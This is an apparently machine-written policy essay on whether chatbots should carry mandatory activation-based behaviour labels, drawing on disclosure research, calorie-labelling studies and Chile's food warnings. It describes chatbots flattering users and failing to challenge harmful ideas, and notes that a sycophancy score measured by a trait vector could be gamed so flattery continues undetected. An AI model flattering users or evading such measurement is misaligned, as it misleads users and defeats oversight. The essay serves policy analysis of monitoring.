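# Should regulators require activation-based behavior labels for chatbots?

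## What an activation-based label is and how disclosure is meant to work

An activation-based label is a notice that shows people how a chatbot is likely to behave, based on measurements from inside its neural network. It might report how empathetic, toxic or sycophantic the chatbot is, where "sycophantic" means tending to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The idea comes from *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), an MIT Media Lab paper that describes such a display for people who design their own chatbots. One of its five suggestions for future work is a standard trait disclosure, likened to a nutritional label, that all chatbot platforms could adopt. The researchers reason that users who saw the same disclosure everywhere would learn to read it and might get better at judging chatbots.

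Pat Pataranutaporn repeated the comparison in July 2026, saying in MIT's interview *3 Questions* (2026) that such tools "could become as commonplace as nutrition labels are for food". He also said that "transparency alone is not enough", since people in the group's experiment trusted their chatbots more after seeing the display but did not design them differently.

Neither text asks for a law. The usual reason for wanting one is that sellers keep quiet about bad news and buyers don't infer from the silence that the news is bad. Before a 1990 act made nutrition labels compulsory in the United States, makers of low-fat salad dressing typically put nutrition labels on it and makers of high-fat dressing did not. Once everyone had to, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly, according to *TMI?*, a law review essay (Bubb, 2015). Film studios benefit from the same mistake by moviegoers.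 *Disclosure*, a review of the psychology and economics of the subject (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), reports that movies withheld from critics do better at first than movies the critics saw and panned. The maker of a flattering chatbot would have a similar reason not to publish its sycophancy score.

### What the label would measure

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that converts text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each number the network computes is called an activation, and the activations at one layer form a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow. Karny and colleagues find the vector for sycophancy by instructing the model to be sycophantic, then instructing it to be the opposite (honest, in their scheme). They average the activations in each case and subtract one average from the other to get a trait vector. When a user later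 writes a system prompt, the instructions that set a chatbot's role and manner before a conversation starts, software measures how far the resulting activations point along the trait vector. This measurement is the activation score. Pataranutaporn compares it to a brain scan, while noting that the model has no human brain. Software can compute the score before the chatbot writes anything, but it needs access to the inside of the model. For most commercial chatbots, the company therefore has to do the measuring or give someone else access.

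### Four forms a mandate could take

Suppose a company offers a companion chatbot, the kind people turn to for company and emotional support, and a user sets one up with the instruction to be supportive. Karny and colleagues warn that an innocent prompt like that can yield a chatbot that never challenges a harmful idea. A regulator who wanted to deal with this through disclosure could require any of the following:

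- A static label. The user sees a sycophancy rating before the first message, and the rating stays the same however the conversation goes.
- A live display. The rating sits beside the chat and updates after every message.
- A threshold warning. The user sees nothing unless the measured value passes a legal limit, and then a mark appears: high in sycophancy.
- An expert filing. The company sends its scores to a regulator or an auditor, and the user never sees them.

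The choice matters a good deal for a product that users can customize. Character.AI, a companion platform, has reported over 20 million monthly users, and Karny and colleagues report that users have made more than 2.7 million chatbots on it. A static label for the underlying model would describe few of those chatbots well, and a static label for each chatbot would still miss any changes during a long conversation. Pataranutaporn's group has since turned to displays that track a conversation as it happens.

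The research on disclosure also covers the four forms unevenly. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), a Harvard study of American disclosure laws, counts a law as a transparency system only if it gives the public comparable facts to reason with. This excludes warnings such as "fasten your seat belt", because experts have already drawn the conclusion. It also excludes ratings that offer no way to look up the underlying facts, and reports meant for officials. Evidence that a food label or a restaurant grade worked therefore does not automatically apply to a threshold warning, still less to a filing.

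### The chain from label to product

A label shown to users works only if every step in a sequence succeeds. Fung and colleagues call this sequence the action cycle and divide it into six parts: a disclosure law, the new information it produces, the user's weighing of that information, the user's action, the company's interpretation of that action, and the company's response. Two years later, in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) argue that such laws work only when the information becomes "embedded" in the everyday routines of users and companies.

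They also distinguish between a law that has effects and one that is effective. If shoppers use a nutrition label to pick cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the label has changed what they buy but done little to reduce heart disease, a main purpose of the law.

The action cycle starts from accurate information, which a sycophancy label cannot take for granted. For the label to work, the measurement first has to be right. People then have to notice it, understand it, and be able and willing to choose differently, and the provider has to change the product in response.

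A disclosure scheme can fail before anyone reads the disclosures if the information is too hard to measure. When American states tried to make hospitals safer by publishing medical errors, one obstacle was that distinguishing errors from other harm to patients could take long investigations and expert judgment. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) advises policymakers to look for another tool when there is no agreed metric. This advice is relevant to chatbots. Karny and colleagues called on the field to develop a standard trait disclosure, which suggests that none was in general use in 2025.

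People then have to notice the label when it could affect their decision. Los Angeles County puts hygiene grades in restaurant windows, where diners are deciding whether to go in, but patients rarely see hospital ratings at the doctor's office. Even well-placed notices can go unnoticed. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey of about 400 articles on product warnings, which found no measurable effect on behavior. Some people also avoid information on purpose, as investors do when they check their portfolios less often after the market has fallen. Similarly, someone who half suspects that a beloved chatbot companion is flattering them may not want to look at the label.

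People misunderstand disclosures more often than designers expect. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) cites a study in which workers understood only about 60 percent of the information on the safety sheets for chemicals they handled. Letter grades and stars avoid much of this problem, but they trade accuracy for simplicity and replace the user's judgment with the policymaker's. A sycophancy grade of C would not distinguish a chatbot that praises bad poetry from one that encourages a ruinous decision. The agency would also have to decide where support becomes sycophancy, and users may reasonably disagree with its decision.

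A user who understands the label may still be unable to act on it. A hygiene grade has little value in a town with one restaurant, and chemical labels in workplaces have had little impact partly because workers find it hard to change jobs or persuade managers to change chemicals. Someone who has talked to the same companion chatbot for months, perhaps as a romantic partner, also finds it hard to switch, even when dozens of others are easily available.

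Fung and colleagues treat a mismatch between users' and policymakers' aims as one of the main obstacles to disclosure, even where people read and use the information. Sycophancy looks like a hard case because, as Pataranutaporn observes, people are drawn to affirmation. Some users would read "high in sycophancy" as a warning, but others might well read it as a recommendation, in which case the label would influence their choices without achieving what policymakers intended.

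In the last step, the provider has to notice that customers are leaving, work out why, and be able to respond. Speed should not be a problem, since a chatbot company can rewrite its default instructions in an afternoon, whereas carmakers may need three or four years to redesign a vehicle. But providers might game the measure. Weil and colleagues describe companies that improve a published measure without changing the underlying outcome, and hospitals that may turn away high-risk patients when they have to publish some safety figures and not others. Factories under American pollution-reporting rules cut their total releases, but some may have substituted unlisted chemicals that were more toxic. Similarly, a chatbot's sycophancy score could fall while it continues to flatter users in ways the trait vector does not detect.

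A disclosure mandate can also do harm, for example by creating misplaced trust. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a finding that 75 percent of consumers take the existence of a privacy policy to mean that a company protects their privacy. The MIT display raised trust without making users any more confident that they could predict their chatbot's behavior. Karny and colleagues interpret this favorably, as a sign that users trusted a visible process without becoming overconfident. But trust that rises regardless of what a label shows is a poor guide to which chatbot deserves it. Disclosure can also affect the people who make it, who may feel less obliged to look after the other side's interests once they know it has been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

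The other risk is that a label takes the place of a stronger rule. Weil and colleagues give the example of mercury in food, where a ban makes more sense than a notice that only some shoppers will heed. As Bubb points out, a regulator who knows what the right choice is for most people will often do better to require it. If officials could show that a certain level of sycophancy harms users of companion chatbots, they could limit it, and a label might mainly reassure people that the problem was being handled.

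### The dispute over mandated disclosure

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to give people information so that they choose better or sellers behave better. Lawyers and economists have argued for years about whether it works. The best-known attack on it is *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, by the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010). They found several hundred disclosure mandates in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, and surveyed empirical studies from many fields. They conclude that mandated disclosure regularly fails, and that the failure is inherent because success takes "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, companies and the people who receive the information. Where it does seem to succeed, they say, the costs generally far outweigh the benefits.

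If each of the five links above had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance of holding. At 70% per link, that chance would fall to about 17%.

Ben-Shahar (2014) rejects better labels as a solution in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the pair's later book. Regulators have already tried summaries, charts, scores and real-time notices, he writes, and disclosure still "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". His example is a mortgage form that a US consumer agency carefully redesigned and tested. The form did well in the laboratory, but at a real closing it is one of at least 50. He calls this the accumulation problem. Every lawmaker's disclosures compete for the same limited public attention, and no single agency can reduce the total. A chatbot label would compete for that attention too. Ben-Shahar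 offers no general replacement for disclosure and thinks that looking for one repeats the mistake.

His critics mostly accept the diagnosis for consumer loans and medical consent forms but deny that it applies more widely. In *Defending Disclosure*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, Wharton legal studies professor Eric Orts lists areas where disclosure seems to work: the Energy Star mark on efficient appliances, fuel economy figures for cars, greenhouse gas reporting, and company accounts. He gives little evidence for these successes, and Energy Star is voluntary, so it is weak evidence about mandates. He also concedes one of the book's more damaging points, that policymakers often adopt disclosure as a political compromise without considering more effective rules.

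Fung and colleagues offer more systematic evidence. The three laws they discuss as highly effective require American companies to publish their accounts, restaurants in Los Angeles County to post hygiene grades, and banks to report their mortgage lending by race, gender, income and neighborhood. The main readers of the mortgage reports were advocacy groups and regulators, not ordinary borrowers. Advocacy groups used the figures to press banks in public, and regulators used them when deciding whether to approve mergers.

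These cases may not generalize well. The researchers closely studied eight laws, which they chose because they were mature and had strong public mandates, and this favors laws that survived. Bubb notes that their 2007 book rates six of the eight as moderately or highly effective, and he doubts that three-quarters of all disclosure laws would earn that rating. He thinks a presumption against disclosure is as unhelpful as a presumption in favor, and that regulators should test each mandate on the evidence. He expects that honest testing would lead to the repeal of many existing mandates.

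Loewenstein and two colleagues describe themselves as strong proponents of disclosure, and one of them, Sunstein, promoted it as head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Yet they found in their review that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive the information, but often changes the conduct of the people who have to give it. Buyers of household appliances, for instance, respond only weakly to energy labels, while manufacturers respond strongly. In the European Union, so many models reached the top A rating that regulators had to add A+ and A++. The reviewers call this the telltale heart effect, after the Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart beating. They suspect that companies overestimate how closely the public is looking. They wonder whether the effect will last once companies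 find out, and they know of no field experiment that has followed buyers and sellers together.

If providers react to the mere prospect of publication, the chain shrinks to two links, accuracy and the provider's response. Chemical manufacturers promised drastic cuts in pollution nearly a year before their first figures came out, when the public had not yet noticed, understood or chosen anything. If each link held four times in five, both would hold almost two times in three. Accuracy also matters far more in this case, because a company that sets out to improve a published number will improve whatever the number measures. Whether a sycophancy score reduces the flattery that users actually receive then depends on how closely the trait vector tracks it.

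A shorter chain also makes the expert filing more attractive, since a filing never needed users to notice anything. But *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a California Law Review article, finds that laws forcing companies to produce information often fail to change their behavior, and that the most promising ones work through a legal mechanism rather than persuasion or economic pressure. A company that files its sycophancy scores with an agency that has no power to act on them would have little reason to lower them.

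## Calorie counts on menus and packages

Calorie labels offer regulators close to the best test of how people respond to labels. Calories are well defined, and a laboratory can check the count by burning a sample of the dish. Diners see the count when they choose their food. If they hardly respond, bad measurement is probably not the reason.

*Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025), a Cochrane systematic review, is the fullest summary of the evidence. It covers 25 studies: 18 randomized trials, one trial whose assignment was not fully random, and six studies that compared purchases before and after labels appeared. Sixteen took place in real restaurants, cafeterias or supermarkets, six in realistic mock-ups and three in laboratories.

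Sixteen randomized studies, with 9,850 participants, measured the calories people selected. On average, labels cut them by 1.8%, or 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal (95% confidence interval: 6 to 15 calories). The reviewers calculated this by multiplying the pooled effect size, 0.06 standard deviations, by 185 calories, their figure for the standard deviation of British adults' meals. They rate this evidence as high certainty, meaning that further research is very unlikely to change their confidence in it. The evidence on what people ate is weaker. Eight studies point to a drop of 35 calories per meal, but all eight took place in laboratories or mock-ups, and the reviewers rate this evidence as low certainty.

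The previous Cochrane review, from 2018, estimated that labels reduced calories purchased by 7.8%, or about 47 calories in the same meal. It relied on three trials and rated the evidence as low certainty. The 2025 review's estimate is less than a quarter as large, and about 95% of its weight comes from studies new to that review. Within the new review, trials at low risk of bias also found a smaller effect than the others, 0.05 standard deviations compared with 0.12. An early, promising result for a chatbot label could easily shrink in the same way.

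The reviewers' main search ended in August 2021, eight months before England made calorie counts compulsory on many menus, so evaluations of that law have to come from other sources.

### What happened under national rules

Since April 2022, cafes, restaurants, pubs and takeaways in England with 250 or more employees have had to show calories wherever customers choose their food, next to a statement that adults need around 2,000 a day. Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling*, surveyed 6,578 customers leaving 330 outlets, half in 2021 and half after the law took effect. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, they found no fall in calories bought, with a central estimate of 11 more calories and an interval from 27 fewer to 50 more.

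*Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling* (Kalbus, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used purchase records from a consumer panel of about 7,500 people. It compared England with Scotland and Wales, where labels were not compulsory, from 13 weeks before the law to 34 weeks after. It too found no evidence of a change, but its interval ranges from a 20% fall to a 12% rise.

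These results don't contradict the newer Cochrane estimate of a 1.8% fall. Customers in Polden's study bought an average of 1,007 calories before the law, so a 1.8% fall would be about 18 calories. That is well inside the study's interval and too small for the panel study to detect. The exit surveys do count against the 2018 estimate, which would have meant a fall of nearly 80 calories, but they had no comparison group, and the first round took place soon after England lifted its Covid restrictions. Kalbus and colleagues discount the newer Cochrane figure because they say its studies came mostly from laboratories. They are mistaken, because studies in real restaurants and shops had most of the weight in that estimate.

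The United States has required calorie counts in chains with 20 or more locations since May 2018, and some states and counties required them earlier. *Menu Labeling and Calories Purchased in Restaurants* (Rummo, Mijanovich and colleagues, 2023) used Taco Bell sales records to study the earlier laws. It matched each of 474 restaurants that had to post calories with a weighted average of similar restaurants that did not. Over the following two years, customers of the labeled restaurants bought 24.7 fewer calories per transaction (about 2.4%) than the comparison predicted. The difference arose because calories purchased rose at the comparison restaurants and barely changed at the labeled ones. About 94% of the labeled restaurants were in California, and the study found no effect outside the state, so the result depends heavily on whether the comparison restaurants were a good match for those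 in California.

Two other American studies disagree. In *Changes in the calorie and nutrient content of purchased fast food meals* (2021), Petimar, Zhang and colleagues followed sales at 104 fast food restaurants in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas before and after the national rule was introduced. They found a drop of 73 calories per transaction, or 4.7%, but had no unlabeled restaurants for comparison. In *Evaluation of the impact of calorie labeling on McDonald's restaurant menus* (2019), Petimar and other colleagues compared McDonald's, which began posting calories voluntarily in 2012, with five chains that had no labels. They found no significant change among adults, teenagers or children.

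Together, these studies suggest an effect between zero and a few percent. The Cochrane figure is the best single estimate because it comes from randomized trials.

### Why labels do less in shops than in laboratories

The Cochrane review found an effect of 0.29 standard deviations in laboratories and 0.05 in both restaurants and stores, or about 54 and 9 calories by the review's own conversion. But only two of the studies in this comparison took place in laboratories, and the difference could be due to chance.

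Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, tested four labels that the French government was considering. They randomly assigned 40 supermarkets to use one of the four labels and 20 to use none. Over ten weeks in 2016, they had 1.9 million stickers put on 1,266 products. Nutri-Score, a color-coded grade from A to E, performed best. It raised purchases of the healthiest third of products by 14% but had no effect on purchases of the least healthy. The nutritional quality of the average basket of labeled food improved by 2.5%, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

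Crosetto and colleagues tested the same four labels in a laboratory. People shopped for their households from a catalog, knowing they would have to buy some of what they picked, and then shopped again with labels added. The effects were on average 17 times as large as in the supermarkets.

Dubois and colleagues offer several explanations. The laboratory shoppers made two sets of choices in one sitting, while real shoppers had weeks to slip back into their habits. The laboratory shoppers had also seen the same catalog without labels minutes earlier, which drew their attention to the labels. Every product in the laboratory carried a label, whereas manufacturers in the supermarket trial could opt out. Finally, the laboratory shoppers knew that researchers were watching, and people who feel watched may choose healthier food.

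Both studies ranked Nutri-Score first and Nutri-Couleurs, a traffic-light label, second. A laboratory test may therefore be a reasonable way to choose between designs for a chatbot label, even if it is a poor guide to how much the chosen label would change behavior. Using laboratory results to estimate that change can badly mislead policymakers. Another research team had used the laboratory results to predict that Nutri-Score could prevent about 7,680 deaths a year in France, and Dubois and colleagues suggest redoing the calculation with their much smaller estimates.

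Shoppers understood Nutri-Score but still mostly bought the same food. Asked to rank three products by nutritional quality, 89% of shoppers in Nutri-Score stores ranked them correctly with the label's help, up from 56% before it arrived. The two labels that listed nutrients separately made people worse at the task. With one of them, Nutri-Couleurs, the share who ranked the products correctly fell from 61% to 28%. A chatbot label with separate scores for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy could have the same problem.

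Nutri-Score worked best on fresh prepared foods such as pizzas and quiches, where quality varied most from product to product. Shoppers gain little from a grade when everything on the shelf gets a similar one, and behavior labels would likewise be of little use if chatbots all scored about the same.

### Noticing the number, comparing it and caring

Essman, Burgoine and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy*, explain what must happen for a calorie label to change what diners choose. Diners must notice the number, want something healthier, and know roughly how much they should eat in a day. The number must also be new information to them, since a person who already assumes that a burger has 900 calories has no reason to order something else after reading that it does.

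Many diners don't notice calorie counts. In Polden and colleagues' surveys, the share of customers who noticed them rose from 16.5% to 31.8% after the law took effect. Of those who noticed, 22% used the information, or about 6% of all customers. Kalbus and colleagues cite similar figures for online takeaway orders: 23% noticed the labels, and 26% of those used them to cut calories. Incomplete compliance is part of the reason. They report that a fifth of the businesses covered by the law showed no calories, and only 15% followed all the guidelines.

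If only 6% of diners use the calorie counts and everyone else changes nothing, each user would have to save about 170 calories to produce an average saving of 11. Polden and colleagues found that people with less education were less likely to notice the labels and much less likely to use them.

Essman and colleagues surveyed 39,625 people in England and in places without such a law, and found a somewhat larger response. The share of people in England who said that nutrition information had led them to order something different rose from 15.2% to 17.7% in the year the law took effect, 2.8 percentage points more than the change elsewhere. But people reported this themselves, and what they ordered instead did not necessarily have fewer calories.

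A calorie count is easier to compare with a reference amount than a sycophancy score would be. Menus in England print the daily figure of 2,000 calories, so a diner can see that a 1,000-calorie meal is half of that. Nobody has established an acceptable level of sycophancy to print on a chatbot's label. A regulator could require the average score of competing chatbots instead, but this would show only how a chatbot compares with its rivals, all of which might be too sycophantic.

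Whether people care about calorie counts depends on when they buy food. Polden and colleagues found that people bought more calories in the evening and at weekends, when many are presumably eating out for pleasure. Someone who opens a companion chatbot after a breakup may likewise care less about its behavior label.

### Do 11 calories matter?

Clarke and colleagues argue that small reductions can matter across a whole population. They cite a British government estimate that an extra 24 calories a day was enough to account for a ten-year weight gain of 9 kg, which was near the top of the range for adults in England. Cutting 11 calories from each of three daily meals would save 33 calories a day.

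That calculation assumes that labels affect every meal. Food prepared away from home supplies only about 300 calories per person per day in Britain, according to Kalbus and colleagues, and 1.8% of that is about 5 calories. That saving may be worth having if labels are cheap, but it is only about a fifth of the saving required for the reviewers' argument. Kalbus and colleagues also cite a model of the English law that predicted obesity would fall by only 0.31% over 20 years, even though it assumed the older, larger saving of 47 calories per meal.

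Tom Sanders, an emeritus professor of nutrition at King's College London, doubts that so small a change would affect weight, because the body compensates for it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane review on calorie labelling and food choices*, he adds that people tire of calorie labels on products they buy regularly. Gareth Hollands, the review's senior author, calls labeling "certainly no silver bullet" in Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption*, and would rather see it used alongside taxes, marketing restrictions and changes to recipes. These estimates cover only customers' choices, so they understate the benefit if restaurants also make their dishes lighter. Chile's warning labels on packaged food are a more direct test of how providers respond.

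The argument from scale would apply to chatbots only if slightly reducing flattery for millions of people did some good. If the harm falls mainly on a few people in crisis, the label needs to reach them, and it is hard to tell from an average whether it does.

Calorie labels also show how an average can hide harm. The studies in the Cochrane review did not report on mental health. *Impact of out-of-home nutrition labelling on people with eating disorders* (Trompeter, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies and found mixed but mostly negative effects. In the one experiment that directly tested people with eating disorders, women chose from a virtual menu. When the menu showed calories, women who met the criteria for anorexia or bulimia ordered fewer calories, and those with binge eating disorder ordered more. Both changes were likely to be harmful, while women without an eating disorder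 did not change how many calories they ordered. The groups were small, with 30 women in the anorexia or bulimia group and 66 in the binge eating disorder group.

Most of the other evidence comes from people's accounts of their own experience. *Does menu calorie labelling cause or exacerbate eating disorders?* (Brealey, Evans and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 399 people with current or past eating disorders, 91% of whom said that calories on menus had caused them difficulties. In another survey, of 583 people, 55% said that the labels might worsen their symptoms, yet 43% supported the policy. But a study that measured symptoms in 299 female students found no change in disordered eating, anxiety or body image when a university cafeteria introduced labels, although it did not select students with diagnosed disorders.

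English law lets restaurants offer a menu without calories on request, but in one study only 12% of 90 outlets had one. Brealey and colleagues want to require such menus, perhaps through a QR code so that customers don't have to ask a waiter. A chatbot company could similarly let users hide a label with a single setting.

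## Chile's front-of-package warning labels

Chile provides the strongest evidence that a mandatory label can change products as well as purchases. Since June 2016, it has required a threshold warning, a black label on the front of packaged foods that exceed a set limit for sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat.

Chile's Congress passed the Ministerio de Salud's *Ley 20606 sobre composición nutricional de los alimentos y su publicidad* in 2012. The law left the design and limits of the warning labels to the health ministry and let officials check labels with their own analyses. The ministry's decree, *Modifica Decreto Supremo Nº 977, de 1996, Reglamento Sanitario de los Alimentos* (2015), required a black octagon with the words "high in" and the nutrient's name. A product gets one octagon for each limit it exceeds, up to four. Foods with no added sugar, sodium or saturated fat are exempt,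 so plain oats have no warning even though they exceed the calorie limit. The decree set out all three stages of limits from the start, which gave companies four years' notice of the strictest ones.

| Limit | June 2016 | June 2018 | June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar in solid food (g per 100 g) | 22.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Calories in solid food (kcal per 100 g) | 350 | 300 | 275 |
| Sodium in solid food (mg per 100 g) | 800 | 500 | 400 |
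| Saturated fat in solid food (g per 100 g) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Sugar in liquids (g per 100 ml) | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Calories in liquids (kcal per 100 ml) | 100 | 80 | 70 |

Schools can't sell foods that exceed the warning-label limits, and companies can't aim advertising for these foods at children under 14, which rules out cartoon characters and free toys. In 2018 the government also banned television advertising of these foods between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., whatever the audience.

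### What happened to breakfast cereal

Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied the law's first stage in the cereal market, where about 60% of products got a warning. Walmart, which makes over 40% of Chile's supermarket sales, gave them its transaction records from May 2015 to March 2018, and they followed 524,000 regular customers. They compared sales of labeled and unlabeled cereals in the same stores, adjusting for price. Sales of the two groups had followed similar trends before the law. Afterwards, sales of labeled cereals fell by an average of 26.4% relative to unlabeled ones, and they had not recovered when the data ended.

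That percentage overstates how many people abandoned labeled cereals. When a shopper buys an unlabeled box instead of a labeled one, labeled sales fall by one box and unlabeled sales rise by one, so the gap between them changes by two boxes.

To find out what drove the change, the researchers surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no warning labels at the time, and asked them to estimate the sugar and calories in each cereal. Respondents were good at judging which cereals were high in sugar (their estimates had a 0.76 correlation with the true values) but poor at judging which were high in calories (0.26). The researchers then split the labeled cereals into two groups by how many calories people thought they contained. Demand for the cereals people had thought were low in calories fell by about 40% relative to unlabeled cereals and stayed down. Demand for those people already thought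 were high in calories dipped at first, but the effect faded within six months.

The survey took place in another country three years after the law took effect, so it is only indirect evidence of what Chileans believed in 2016. Still, the difference between the two groups is large and fits the idea that a warning works by telling people something they didn't know.

Switching to another cereal did not save many calories. Barahona and colleagues built an economic model of the cereal market to estimate the labels' effect if companies had changed nothing. The labels would have cut the sugar people got from cereal by 6.8% but the calories by only 0.6%, less than the 1.8% cut that calorie counts produce in trials. Cereals vary much less in calories than in sugar, so a shopper who avoids a cereal with a warning often buys one with nearly as many calories.

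### Bunching

Companies also changed their recipes. Average sugar in cereals fell 11.5%, from 21.5 to 19.1 g per 100 g, and average calories fell 2.8%. The researchers weighted each cereal by its sales before the law, so these figures reflect recipe changes rather than changes in what people bought.

Many of the new recipes ended up just below a limit, a pattern economists call bunching. Suppose a cereal with 25 g of sugar per 100 g carries a sugar warning. It would still carry the warning at 22.6 g, but not at 22.4 g. The manufacturer has good reason to replace 2.6 g of the sugar, about a tenth, with something like stevia. It has little reason to replace more, because that would cost more and bring no extra reward. A child who eats a 30 g bowl then gets 6.7 g of sugar instead of 7.5 g.

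A cereal with 40 g of sugar would have to lose 17.6 g to avoid the same warning. In the researchers' model, the added production cost rises with the square of the reduction, so this reduction would add about 46 times as much to the cost of each box as the smaller one, if the two cereals were otherwise alike. The manufacturer will probably keep the recipe and accept the warning. A cereal with 20 g already avoids the warning, so its manufacturer has no reason to change the recipe.

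Of the 27 cereals over the sugar limit in 2016, nine were below it by 2018, and six of those had between 20 and 22.5 g. Managers at the two largest cereal companies told the researchers that they didn't want customers to notice any difference and used blind taste tests to make sure. The researchers estimate that reformulation raised production costs by an average of 4.4% of the price of cereal.

They also used the model to estimate the policy's value to shoppers, counting health, price and taste. If companies had not responded, the average shopper would have gained the equivalent of $0.27 a year. Price changes alone would have reduced this to $0.25. With changes to both prices and recipes, the gain was $0.46, 70% more than if companies had not responded. These are small sums even for one type of food. The policy gave shoppers only 8% of what they would have gained from knowing exactly what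 was in every box.

Bunching also makes the absence of a warning less informative. In the model, the health gain from reformulation came from reducing calories. Reducing sugar brought no net benefit, because cereals reformulated to fall just under the limit raised the average sugar content of the unlabeled group. Interviews in Chile suggested that shoppers didn't realize this was happening.

### The rest of the supermarket

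The law worked better on cereal than on many other foods. *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to all the food that Walmart's regular customers bought. Sugar per dollar spent fell by 9%, from 27.3 to 24.9 g, and calories per dollar fell by 6%, from 488 to 457. These declines came partly from manufacturers changing their recipes and partly from shoppers choosing different products. But this is a before-and-after comparison, with no comparison group of shoppers unaffected by the law.

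People switched to similar products and rarely to a different kind of food. Cereal accounted for 9.9% of breakfast spending both before and after the law, so shoppers who put back a labeled cereal seem to have picked another cereal rather than a different breakfast food. Sales of labeled products fell by 25 to 30% relative to unlabeled ones for cereal and toasted bread, but by only about 10% for soft drinks and ice cream, and did not change notably for burgers and candy. Soft drink sales probably fell less because people already knew which drinks were sugary. In the Argentine survey, the correlation between estimated and actual sugar was 0.94 for soft drinks.

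Reformulation was even more uneven. Nearly all yogurts that had been above the sugar limit were below it by 2018, compared with about 5% of cookies (the paper also gives this figure as "fewer than 10%"). Yogurt makers can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener, but sugar gives a cookie much of its bulk, and cookies made without it may crumble.

Shoppers did 59% of their spending in categories where the warnings barely distinguished one product from another. About 16% of spending went to categories such as candy and chocolate, where nearly every product had a warning, and 43% went to categories such as packaged fruit and salads, where almost none did. When two chocolate bars both had an octagon, the label didn't help a shopper choose between them.

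Companies reformulated further in response to stricter limits. In *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages* (2025), Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues compared best-selling products from every year they studied against the final limits. Before the law, 70.8% of products exceeded at least one limit. The share fell to 63.4% in 2017 and 52.5% in 2020, so the reformulation outlasted the publicity. The share of breakfast cereals over the sugar limit fell by 40 percentage points, while the share of candies hardly changed.

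Some companies may have improved one nutritional measure at the expense of another. Barahona and colleagues report little evidence of this in their follow-up, but their table shows that solid foods reformulated to avoid the sugar warning gained an average of 206 mg of sodium per 100 g. Unless that figure is a misprint, it is a substantial trade-off.

*Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat* (Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues, 2024) compared what a separate panel of 2,844 households bought up to June 2019 with a projection based on three years of pre-law trends. During the second stage, households bought 20.2% less sugar and 8.3% fewer calories than projected. Most of the fall in sugar came from drinks.

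The estimated effect depends heavily on the projection. For the first stage, Taillie and colleagues estimate a fall of 8.8% in calories and 17.6% in sugar. *Estimating the dietary and health impact of implementing front-of-pack nutrition labeling*, a Canadian modeling study, cites an earlier evaluation that used data only from 2015 onward and found falls of 3.5% and 10.2%. Taillie and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results change with a shorter baseline. It is fairly clear that Chileans bought less sugar after the law, but much less clear how much of the fall the law caused. None of these studies measured whether people lost weight.

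### Separating the labels from the bans

The school and advertising bans began at the same time as the labels, and Taillie and colleagues evaluate them together. Their second-stage estimates also include the effect of the daytime television ban. They cite a study that found a 63% drop in television advertising of foods over the limits during that stage. The Walmart data end before the television ban began, but they cover the period when companies could no longer advertise these foods to children.

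The best evidence that labels matter on their own comes from the months before the law took effect, when labeled packages reached some stores earlier than others. Barahona and colleagues report that Araya, Elberg and two colleagues used these differences in timing and found that labels reduced demand for cereal but not for chocolate or cookies. The bans cannot explain this result because they were not yet in force, but the study covers only a very short period.

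Cereal purchases also suggest that the labels were responsible. The lasting fall in demand was among cereals that people had wrongly thought were low in calories. A ban on advertising to children should mostly reduce demand for sweet cereals with cartoon mascots, which few parents mistake for health food.

Why companies changed their recipes is less clear. A manufacturer that gets a children's cereal below every limit avoids the warnings, keeps its mascot and can still sell to schools. The 2023 model leaves out advertising, although Barahona and colleagues say their main findings hold when they relax this assumption. Some of the reformulation may therefore be a response to the bans on mascots and school sales, and labels alone might lead to less of it.

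A sycophancy warning alone would be a weaker policy than Chile's. A regulator hoping for similar results might also need to restrict chatbots that exceed the warning's limit, for example by forbidding companies to market a companion chatbot to children while its score is above that limit.

### When a threshold warning works

Like a calorie count, a warning is useful only if people learn something new from it. A sycophancy warning might surprise someone who relies on a chatbot for frank advice about a business plan, but someone who chose a companion chatbot because it always takes their side would learn little from it.

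For a warning to work, people also have to want the alternatives it helps them find. Barahona and colleagues compare labels with sugar taxes and find that labels work better than taxes when people lack information, but worse when they lack self-control. If people know that a chatbot flatters them and keep using it anyway, the problem looks more like a lack of self-control, and a warning is probably the wrong tool.

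For a warning label to change what people choose, they need a close substitute without the warning. Chileans switched to other cereals rather than giving up cereal, and users of companion chatbots would probably find it easier to switch companions than to give them up, though switching is hard.

Warning labels lead companies to reformulate only if the change is cheap and customers accept the new product. Chatbots, like yogurt, seem to meet the first condition, since rewriting a chatbot's instructions costs very little. But if praise is much of what users come for, removing it may ruin the product, as removing sugar can ruin a cookie. The company might then prefer to keep the praise and accept the warning.

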